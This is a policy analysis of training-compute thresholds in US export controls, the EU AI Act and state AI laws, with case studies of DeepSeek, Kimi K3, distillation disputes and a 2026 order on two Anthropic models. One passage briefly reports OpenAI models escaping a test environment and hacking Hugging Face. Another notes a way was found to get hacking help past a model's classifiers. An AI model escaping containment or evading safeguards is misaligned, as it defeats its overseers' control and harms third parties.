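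Other commenters wanted a simpler rule that was still strict. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, by the Washington think tank IAPS, warned that complex rules could strain relations with allies, but asked BIS to protect important models stored abroad from theft. Someone could agree with both points and still think 10^26 operations was the wrong test.

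### The decision not to enforce the rule

The Trump administration made the announcement in a press release of 12 and 13 May 2025. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS's complaint that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and would hold back American innovation. BIS promised a much simpler replacement. These complaints apply more to the tiers and quotas than to the entry on weights, and none of them is an argument against measuring compute. According to Akin, BIS issued three guidance documents at the same time, all about chips. Nextgov noted that the new measures did not address the control on weights.

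Because the announcement came before the compliance date, there is no record of how 4E091 would have worked. Developers might have stopped training just below 10^26 operations, as Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the chip limits, but they never had a reason to. BIS never had to check a developer's count or decide which benchmarks to use. The control might also have blocked few sales, because BIS itself said that developers kept their most advanced closed weights to themselves. The case is therefore good evidence of how hard such a limit is to draft, but it provides almost none on whether the limit would have kept a model out of China. Nor does the decision to drop the rule show that compute thresholds fail, since the government never tried this one.

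BIS has not formally withdrawn the Diffusion Rule either. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but pulled it back in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In its published agenda for that final rule, the government referred to rescinding "portions" of the Diffusion Rule but did not specify whether 4E091 was one of them.

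Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, to examine the 2025 announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule remains legally in effect until Commerce completes the steps to rescind it, and that Commerce had taken none of them. GAO found that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also counted as a rule, and that Commerce should have submitted that decision to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury later reported that BIS had not submitted the decision or said whether it would.

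eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, which exempts companies in the favoured countries, was still in the federal code in late August 2026, although the AGORA database lists the Diffusion Rule as defunct. The large rule that BIS issued in November 2026 deals with chips and remote access to them. As long as 4E091 stays in the code, a later administration could probably start enforcing it, with the limit still at 10^26 operations, by changing its instructions to staff.

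## Reporting laws in Europe and US states that start from training compute

The US government never enforced its compute limit on exports of model weights, but the EU and three US states use similar limits in reporting laws. Under a reporting law, a developer can release its model as long as it assesses the risks, publishes or files certain documents and tells officials about serious incidents. Lawmakers can accept a cruder threshold for reporting than for export controls, because a developer whose harmless model crosses it just does some unnecessary paperwork. An export control like 4E091 could have stopped the same developer from sending its weights to most countries.

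### The 2023 executive order

President Biden introduced the threshold of 10^26 training operations in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register. He wanted reports on models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping to make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. The government had no agreed test for such abilities. Until the Commerce Department set better technical conditions, companies had to report any model trained above the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because these models are much smaller but might still help someone design a pathogen.

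Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm. They also had to report any computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, which could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 to collect the reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

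### The EU's presumption at 10^25

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. That figure was still in the European Commission's text of *Article 51* in late July 2026. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times that many operations.

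Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If it will exceed 10^25 floating-point operations, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If not, they have to keep track of the total, because later training could still take the model over the threshold.

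A provider can argue in its notification that the model doesn't belong in the class, but it has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. Safeguards don't count as a reason for exclusion, since the Commission regards the underlying risk as still present. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

Rebuttal should get easier over time for a model of a given size, because the comparison is always with the best current models. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations was close to the frontier in 2023, but a provider that trains one of that size in late 2026 can probably point to many stronger models. The Commission expects the standard for high-impact capabilities to rise, but the compute figure stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

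The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces. The criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, training compute, the types of input and output, and the number of users. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, the Act presumes that it has a high impact on the market. Another criterion covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use.

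That criterion is the closest the Act comes to a test of research ability. The European Commission advises in its guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation. It could therefore designate a model trained with little compute because the model can run experiments by itself. But Annex XIII sets no score for autonomy and lists no research tasks, so a developer can't tell in advance whether its model qualifies.

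The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, calls compute one of several "relevant approximations" for ability and anticipates that benchmarks will supplement it. Until the Commission adopts such benchmarks, a provider's duty to notify depends only on compute. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and the systemic-risk criteria a lower one.

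### What counts as training compute in the EU

Providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including compute for fine-tuning and for generating unpublished synthetic data, even if the developer discards some of that data. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute for attempts that a model writes during reinforcement learning probably counts for the same reason. Providers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate models that grade answers.

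When a model is distilled from a stronger one, these laws can also leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. BIS would have counted that compute if the stronger model's weights were unpublished. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, mostly on unpublished text from a competitor's closed model. The competitor's model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and 10^24 to generate the text.

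EU total: 5 × 10^24 + 1 × 10^24 = 6 × 10^24

BIS total: 5 × 10^24 + 1 × 10^24 + 8 × 10^25 = 8.6 × 10^25

The EU's method spares the company from having to find out its competitor's total, but it leaves the distilled model below the threshold.

The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. A provider could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 for a model whose true total is 1.1 × 10^25, and so never notify the Commission. This does little harm under a reporting law, since a model just above the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one just below it. Under an export control, the same error could make a shipment illegal.

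A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. The Commission expects few modifications to reach this level for now. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its provider from the systemic-risk duties, although it would have exempted the model from 4E091 entirely.

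### What the EU asks of providers above the limit

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the extra duties: providers have to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The operation count only determines which providers have these duties. Providers and the Commission still have to find out from the evaluations whether the model is dangerous, and in what way.

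Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office, which enforces these duties for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (Boursorama, 2026) reports that more than thirty companies received them.

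Only about ten of those companies, the ones with the most advanced models, got questions about safety, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She added that the models were becoming harder to evaluate. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, according to a New York Times article that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. A unit of that size can question ten companies in some depth, but probably not every company that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations.

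The Act leaves a gap for automated AI research because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A company might therefore avoid the extra duties for an unreleased model that it uses to develop a stronger one. However, the Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, so a provider and the Commission could disagree about where research ends. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Uuk, the general exemption for testing before release made it unclear how far the Act applied to the incident.

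### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws use Biden's figure of 10^26 and add a revenue test. California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's legislature first passed a version of its law, the RAISE Act, that was based on how much a developer spent on compute and also covered some models distilled from a frontier model. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, and Illinois took the same approach in 2026. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit requirement.

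| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Yearly revenue that triggers the heaviest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

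In California, any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has to publish a report on the model when it releases it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours. Developers that also meet the revenue threshold have to publish a safety framework and follow it.

In the framework, a California developer must explain how it decides whether a model has abilities that could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and that involves a listed danger, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The developer chooses its own capability thresholds and the tests for them. SB 53 also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, and large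 developers have to send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state. This makes it better suited than the AI Act to a company that keeps its best model for AI research in-house.

The Illinois audits also leave developers to judge most of the danger themselves. According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements for its framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents to do this. Auditors need experience in frontier model safety and must have no financial conflict of interest, according to Clark Hill. A company with a weak framework could probably pass by following it carefully. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules.

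The revenue test spares small companies the cost of the heavier duties, but it would work poorly for export control because a strong model's weights are just as useful to a foreign buyer if a start-up made them.

Changing the compute figure is slower in the states than in the EU. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but the legislature has to pass any change. New York and Illinois also wrote 10^26 into their statutes, so their legislatures would normally have to change the figure.

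### How many models will pass the thresholds

A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs get larger. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed 10^25 and 10^26 operations by the end of each year through 2028. They started by projecting the total compute used for AI worldwide. They combined two estimates of its annual growth, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, and gave the lower one three times the weight, for an average of about 4.1-fold a year.

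They assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. To divide the training compute among models, they used the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of all training compute. The largest model's share had varied a lot, so they drew it at random from a range of 5% to 50%. They ran the calculation 1,000 times.

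| End of year | Models above 10^25, median (90% range) | Models above 10^26, median (90% range) | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 |

In the median forecast, the number of models released each year above 10^25 FLOP also grows, from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its 90% ranges. But the test was lenient, because they had used the same years to set up the method and some of the ranges were wide.

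Early counts fit the forecast. The research group Epoch AI had found 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and 30, including two above 10^26, by mid-April 2025. At that pace, the total would have reached about 45 by December, equal to the forecast's median. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months, in line with the median increase of 32 for that year. This expectation is weaker evidence than a count. The leading American companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it.

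The number of models regulators deal with could be higher or lower than these totals. Kumar and Manning include models released only in China, where the EU and US rules would not apply, but leave out modified versions that might bring new companies under the rules. The Commission treats everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as a single model, even if the provider sells several versions under different names.

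Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would cut the median projection for the number of models above it in 2028 from 165 to 81. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. But the number of models above 10^26 is growing faster than the number above 10^25, so the Commission would soon have to raise the threshold again.

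A relative threshold would avoid this. The median forecast is that a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, with no upward trend. To see why, suppose the largest model uses 20% of the year's training compute, and it and all the models within a factor of ten of it together use 90%. The others in that group then share 70%, and each uses between 2% and 20%, so there are between four and 35 of them. These limits stay the same as the world's total compute grows. The number of models covered does depend on how concentrated the industry is, and the forecast's 90% range for 2028 is 7 to 35.

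A relative threshold covers a steady number of models, which suits an office with a fixed staff. But a developer might not know whether its model was covered if a competitor kept the size of a larger one secret. Kumar and Manning also point out that a relative threshold makes less sense if the danger depends on a model's absolute compute, because a model doesn't become safer when someone trains a bigger one.

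For export control, the relevant comparison is between a model and what a rival already has. Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a model that was the largest on release would fall below a tenth of the new largest model's compute after about a year and a half. If Chinese models are eight months behind, as IFP estimates, a licence requirement based on this threshold would still apply to the model for most of a year after Chinese developers had matched it.

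## DeepSeek, Kimi and what they show about training compute as a measure of ability

A compute threshold makes sense for export control only if models below it are usually weaker than models above it. Two Chinese companies have released models that put this in doubt. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, did about as well as a Meta model trained with more than ten times the compute. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, came close to the best American models on many tests, and Moonshot probably trained it with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

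### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek's technical report gives the numbers needed for the standard estimate of training compute. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and a thirtieth of 10^26. DeepSeek also reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training on H800s, which Nvidia designed to meet the 2022 export limits. At full 16-bit speed, those hours would give about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, so the estimate implies that the chips ran at about 35% of their peak, which is ordinary for a large run.

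Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 and Llama both scored about 88.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. V3 solved 90% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 74% for Llama. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects, V3 fixed 42% and Llama 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 51%, but Anthropic has not disclosed the model's training compute.

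In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3's base model to reason at length before answering. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%. On graduate-level science questions o1 was ahead, with 75.7% to R1's 71.5%.

Neither model would have crossed the American or the European threshold. But OpenAI had previewed o1 four months before DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek was using much less compute to match an existing level of ability, which is easier than reaching a new level first. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, later found that DeepSeek's models performed worse and cost more than American ones.

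### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and acknowledged that it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The model card, also titled *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters. The announcement gives no token count, so any compute total is a guess. Moonshot trained its previous model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). Pre-training K3 would have taken about 9.7 × 10^24 operations with that many tokens, or 2.2 × 10^25 with the 36 trillion used for Qwen3. Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

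Reinforcement learning adds to these figures. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, small virtual machines in which the model practises tasks, for training and evaluation. Writing a token and then training on it takes roughly eight operations per active parameter, two for the writing and six for the training. To get from 2.2 × 10^25 operations to 10^26, K3 would have had to practise on about 94 trillion tokens. That averages 1.8 million per sandbox, nearly twice as much text as the model can handle at once. K3 therefore probably stayed below 10^26, though it may well have crossed 10^25. The calculation doesn't prove that K3 stayed below 10^26, because some reinforcement learning needs no sandbox.

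How close K3 came to the frontier depends on the test. K3 scored 57.1 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 58.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59.9 for Fable 5, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* reports that a preliminary result on Epoch AI's index put K3 about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

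The gap was wider in hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best American models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 cases, and K3 did so in none.

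Moonshot's own results on AI research tasks look stronger. On PostTrain Bench, which tests how well a model can improve another model through further training, K3 scored 36.6, compared with 41.4 for Fable 5 and 34.6 for Sol. Moonshot also says that an early version of K3 did most of its team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. If so, a model that probably falls below the American threshold was already doing some of the work of AI development.

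### Better algorithms

Better algorithms, more inference compute, reinforcement learning and distillation can each raise a model's ability without a matching rise in training compute. Better algorithms usually come from changes to the network's design, the training procedure or the choice of data.

K3's design has examples of this. Its mixture-of-experts layers contain 896 small networks, called experts. Each token goes to only 16 of them, but the model can store knowledge in all 896. Moonshot also changed the attention layers, which let tokens exchange information. A standard attention layer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. K3 replaces three quarters of these layers with a type that keeps a running summary of fixed size.

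Moonshot says that its changes together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier. Moonshot trained K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10^24 operations. With the K3 methods, it could in principle train an equally good model with about 1.2 × 10^24 operations.

The gain at a single company may not be typical. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of five to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. They measured how well models predict text, and their data ended before reasoning models such as o1 and R1 appeared, so the estimate leaves out much of the recent progress on difficult tasks.

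### More compute when the model runs

Besides reasoning for longer, a finished model can try a problem many times and choose among the answers. R1-Zero, an experimental version of DeepSeek's R1, solved 71.0% of the AIME problems with one attempt each. It solved 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts, using 64 times the inference compute.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute developers can save by using more compute at inference. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute typically reduces the training compute needed about 100-fold. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26 if it used that much extra inference compute for each answer. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the usual inference compute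 reduces the training compute needed 1,000- to 10,000-fold. These figures are rough because they come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

The method works best when answers are easy to check, as with a program that has good tests or an experiment that takes minutes. It helps less with deciding which month-long project to start. It also shifts computation from the developer's training run to each use of the model, so serving users takes more chips. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within 48 hours of releasing K3 because demand had strained its chip capacity, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Chip controls can therefore limit this route to higher ability even though a training-compute threshold for models cannot.

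### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by giving V3's base model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and coding. A program scored the model's attempts, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Its AIME score, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

By DeepSeek's later account, this took about 101,000 hours on H800 chips, less than 4% of the 2.79 million hours it had spent on V3. All the work on R1 took about 147,000 hours, or roughly 5%. Counting reinforcement learning towards the total, as the EU and California do, would barely have changed the figure for R1. But a small amount of compute spent on reinforcement learning improved some abilities much more than the same amount of pre-training would have.

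Older advice on thresholds would have missed R1's fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning with about 14% of the original compute improved a language model's performance by only about 2%. They recommended that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute, a limit that R1 would not have reached.

Moonshot used reinforcement learning on a much larger scale for K3. It trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and combined their skills in the final model. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training compute, regulators will find the total harder to estimate from outside. They can estimate the compute used for pre-training from a published parameter count and token count, but the compute used for reinforcement learning depends on how many attempts the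 model wrote and how long they were.

### Distillation and the dispute over it

A student model distilled from a stronger teacher learns from worked solutions instead of finding them by trial and error. DeepSeek compared the two approaches on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 47.0% on the AIME after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% when trained instead on about 800,000 examples produced by DeepSeek's own models. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model can reduce training compute by a factor of up to about ten.

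Distillation can use a small amount of text. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. Reuters adds that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

The US government says that Chinese companies have distilled American models without permission. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, Chiacu reported for Reuters. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Bloomberg that it was too early to say whether recent Chinese models drew on OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

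In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six companies of collecting billions of tokens from American models. It named Fable 5 as a source for Kimi K3 and GPT-4o as a source for Kimi K2. It also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure leaves out the cost of the data.

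The agencies published no logs or samples that would let outsiders check this, and their dates conflict. They say that DeepSeek distilled American models for V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and got the dates wrong. DeepSeek said in a 2025 article in *Nature* that V3's pre-training data contained web pages with answers from OpenAI models, but that it had not included them on purpose.

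China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the July accusations as lacking any evidence (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It pointed to the very short time between the American and Chinese releases, and said that many American companies distil Chinese models too. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that a Chinese embassy spokesperson dismissed the September accusations as an attack on China's progress. Chinese officials took a softer line in private. Reuters reports that in talks in July they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property.

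*On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* concludes that Moonshot distilled Claude but that this explains only part of K3's ability. It also passes on a suggestion that K3 is weak at hacking because Fable refuses many hacking requests, so a model trained on its answers would see few examples. The government test results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if Moonshot had put less work into hacking.

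The dispute affects how to interpret K3's compute total. If Moonshot relied heavily on Fable, the total leaves out compute that Anthropic paid for, some of which the method in BIS's 2025 control would have added back. If it did not, K3's ability owes more to good algorithms and reinforcement learning. The total understates K3's ability in either case, but officials who wanted to correct for distillation would first have to resolve the dispute between Washington and Beijing.

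### How fast a limit of 10^26 becomes outdated

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. The time until that ability costs a tenth as much, in years, is

t = log 10 / log r

The table applies this to a limit of 10^26 operations, using Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain, a 3-fold fall close to Epoch AI's estimate, and a much faster 10-fold fall. BIS chose that limit in January 2025. The last column shows how many operations an ability that needed 10^26 then would need 23 months later.

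| Yearly fall in compute needed | Months until a 10^26 ability costs 10^25 | Cost in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | 12 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

Epoch AI's range for pre-training does not extend to a 10-fold fall in the compute needed for a given ability, but reinforcement learning and distillation add to the gains from better pre-training, so the overall fall could be that fast for tasks such as mathematics and coding. Even at 3-fold, a developer could now reach the abilities that worried BIS in January 2025 with little more training compute than the EU's threshold. That amount is within the plausible range for K3's training compute.

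At that rate, BIS would have had to lower its limit to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two to keep covering models of the same ability. But regulators are under pressure to raise their limits to keep the number of covered models manageable, and they can't do both with a single limit.

### Hooker's objection and the largest training runs

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Scaling laws predict fairly well how accurately a model will predict text, but they are much worse at predicting which tasks it will be able to do. A government that sets a compute threshold for future models is therefore guessing which dangerous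 abilities will appear at that level of compute.

Hooker also gave examples of small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which she ranked above Falcon 180B from the year before. By the standard estimate, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train, five times as many as Llama. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her complaint that compute thresholds "completely ignored" many large improvements because these add nothing to training compute. If governments kept the thresholds, Hooker wanted the thresholds to change with the technology and to combine compute with other measures of risk.

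Pistillo and Villalobos share many of these concerns but would keep the compute threshold and correct how compute is counted. Officials would treat a distilled model as if it had used up to ten times its actual compute. With a tenfold correction, V3 would count as 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below the American one. Each correction depends on an estimate of how much ability a technique adds, so the corrected total is partly a measure of ability.

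Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the largest training runs still produce the strongest models. Epoch AI finds that American companies, which have far more chips, have developed every frontier model since 2023. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The gap may be shrinking, at least in some areas. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found leading open models four to seven months behind in narrow hacking tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

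Moonshot's strategy also supports the reply. Moonshot argues in its technical report that open developers have improved post-training while neglecting larger pre-training runs, and that they will fall further behind the best closed models if they continue. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2, and Moonshot reportedly wants more Nvidia chips for a much larger successor.

A developer can be only seven months behind the leader while using much less compute. The largest training runs have grown about 4.5-fold a year. If algorithms also improve 3-fold a year, effective compute at the frontier grows 13.5-fold a year, or about 4.6-fold (13.5^(7/12)) over seven months. A Chinese developer with the same algorithms as the current leader could therefore be seven months behind with about a fifth of the leader's compute. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, it could use about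 a ninth. Distillation would further reduce the compute it needs.

This evidence supports using compute to compare models from the same period that were built with similar methods. It gives little support to a fixed limit, which counts an operation in 2026 the same as one in 2024. Compute is also only one source of progress, even at the frontier, since METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in compute.

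### Rented chips and other gaps in coverage

Some of the failures people attribute to compute thresholds are gaps in coverage, where the rule doesn't apply to a transfer at all. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* treats K3 as a new reason to doubt that US export controls work, but K3 may be an example of such a gap. The controls limited the chips that Chinese companies could buy, and Moonshot seems to have found ways to use those chips without buying them.

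Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He did not claim that it trained K3 there. According to Asianet Newsable, The Information reported that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, through at least two Chinese cloud companies because neither had enough chips alone.

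Whether the access was legal depends on how Moonshot got it. If Moonshot or its suppliers bought the servers without the licence that a Chinese company needs even abroad, somebody broke the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* explains that renting time on another company's chips abroad was a loophole. BIS restricted such rentals only in November 2026. Even a perfect test of research ability would have made no difference in either case, because Moonshot was training its own model, not importing an American one.

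The 2025 control on weights also applied to models trained abroad on American chips. Even if the government had enforced it, K3 would probably have been exempt, both because its training compute was below the threshold and because Moonshot published the weights. A threshold based on research ability could have removed the first exemption but not the second. The control also didn't cover distillation through online accounts, because it did not restrict online access.

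Splitting a training run between companies also makes the compute total harder for outsiders to check. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that a cloud company's records cover only its own machines, and that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to verify the totals developers report. If Moonshot did use two cloud companies, each saw only part of the run. Once K3's weights were public, anyone with enough chips could test its abilities without Moonshot's cooperation, but by then it was too late to control who had the weights.

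## The 2026 US order against two Anthropic models, and China's draft control list

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to block foreigners' access to particular AI models, which the unenforced 2025 control on weights had never done. The order used neither a compute threshold nor a test of research ability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after officials learned of a way to get hacking help out of one of them. The order lasted 18 days. In October China published a draft control list that relies on model size and world rankings instead.

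### From the executive order to the shutdown

The administration had been worried about AI and hacking since April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed security officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing new models.

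Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

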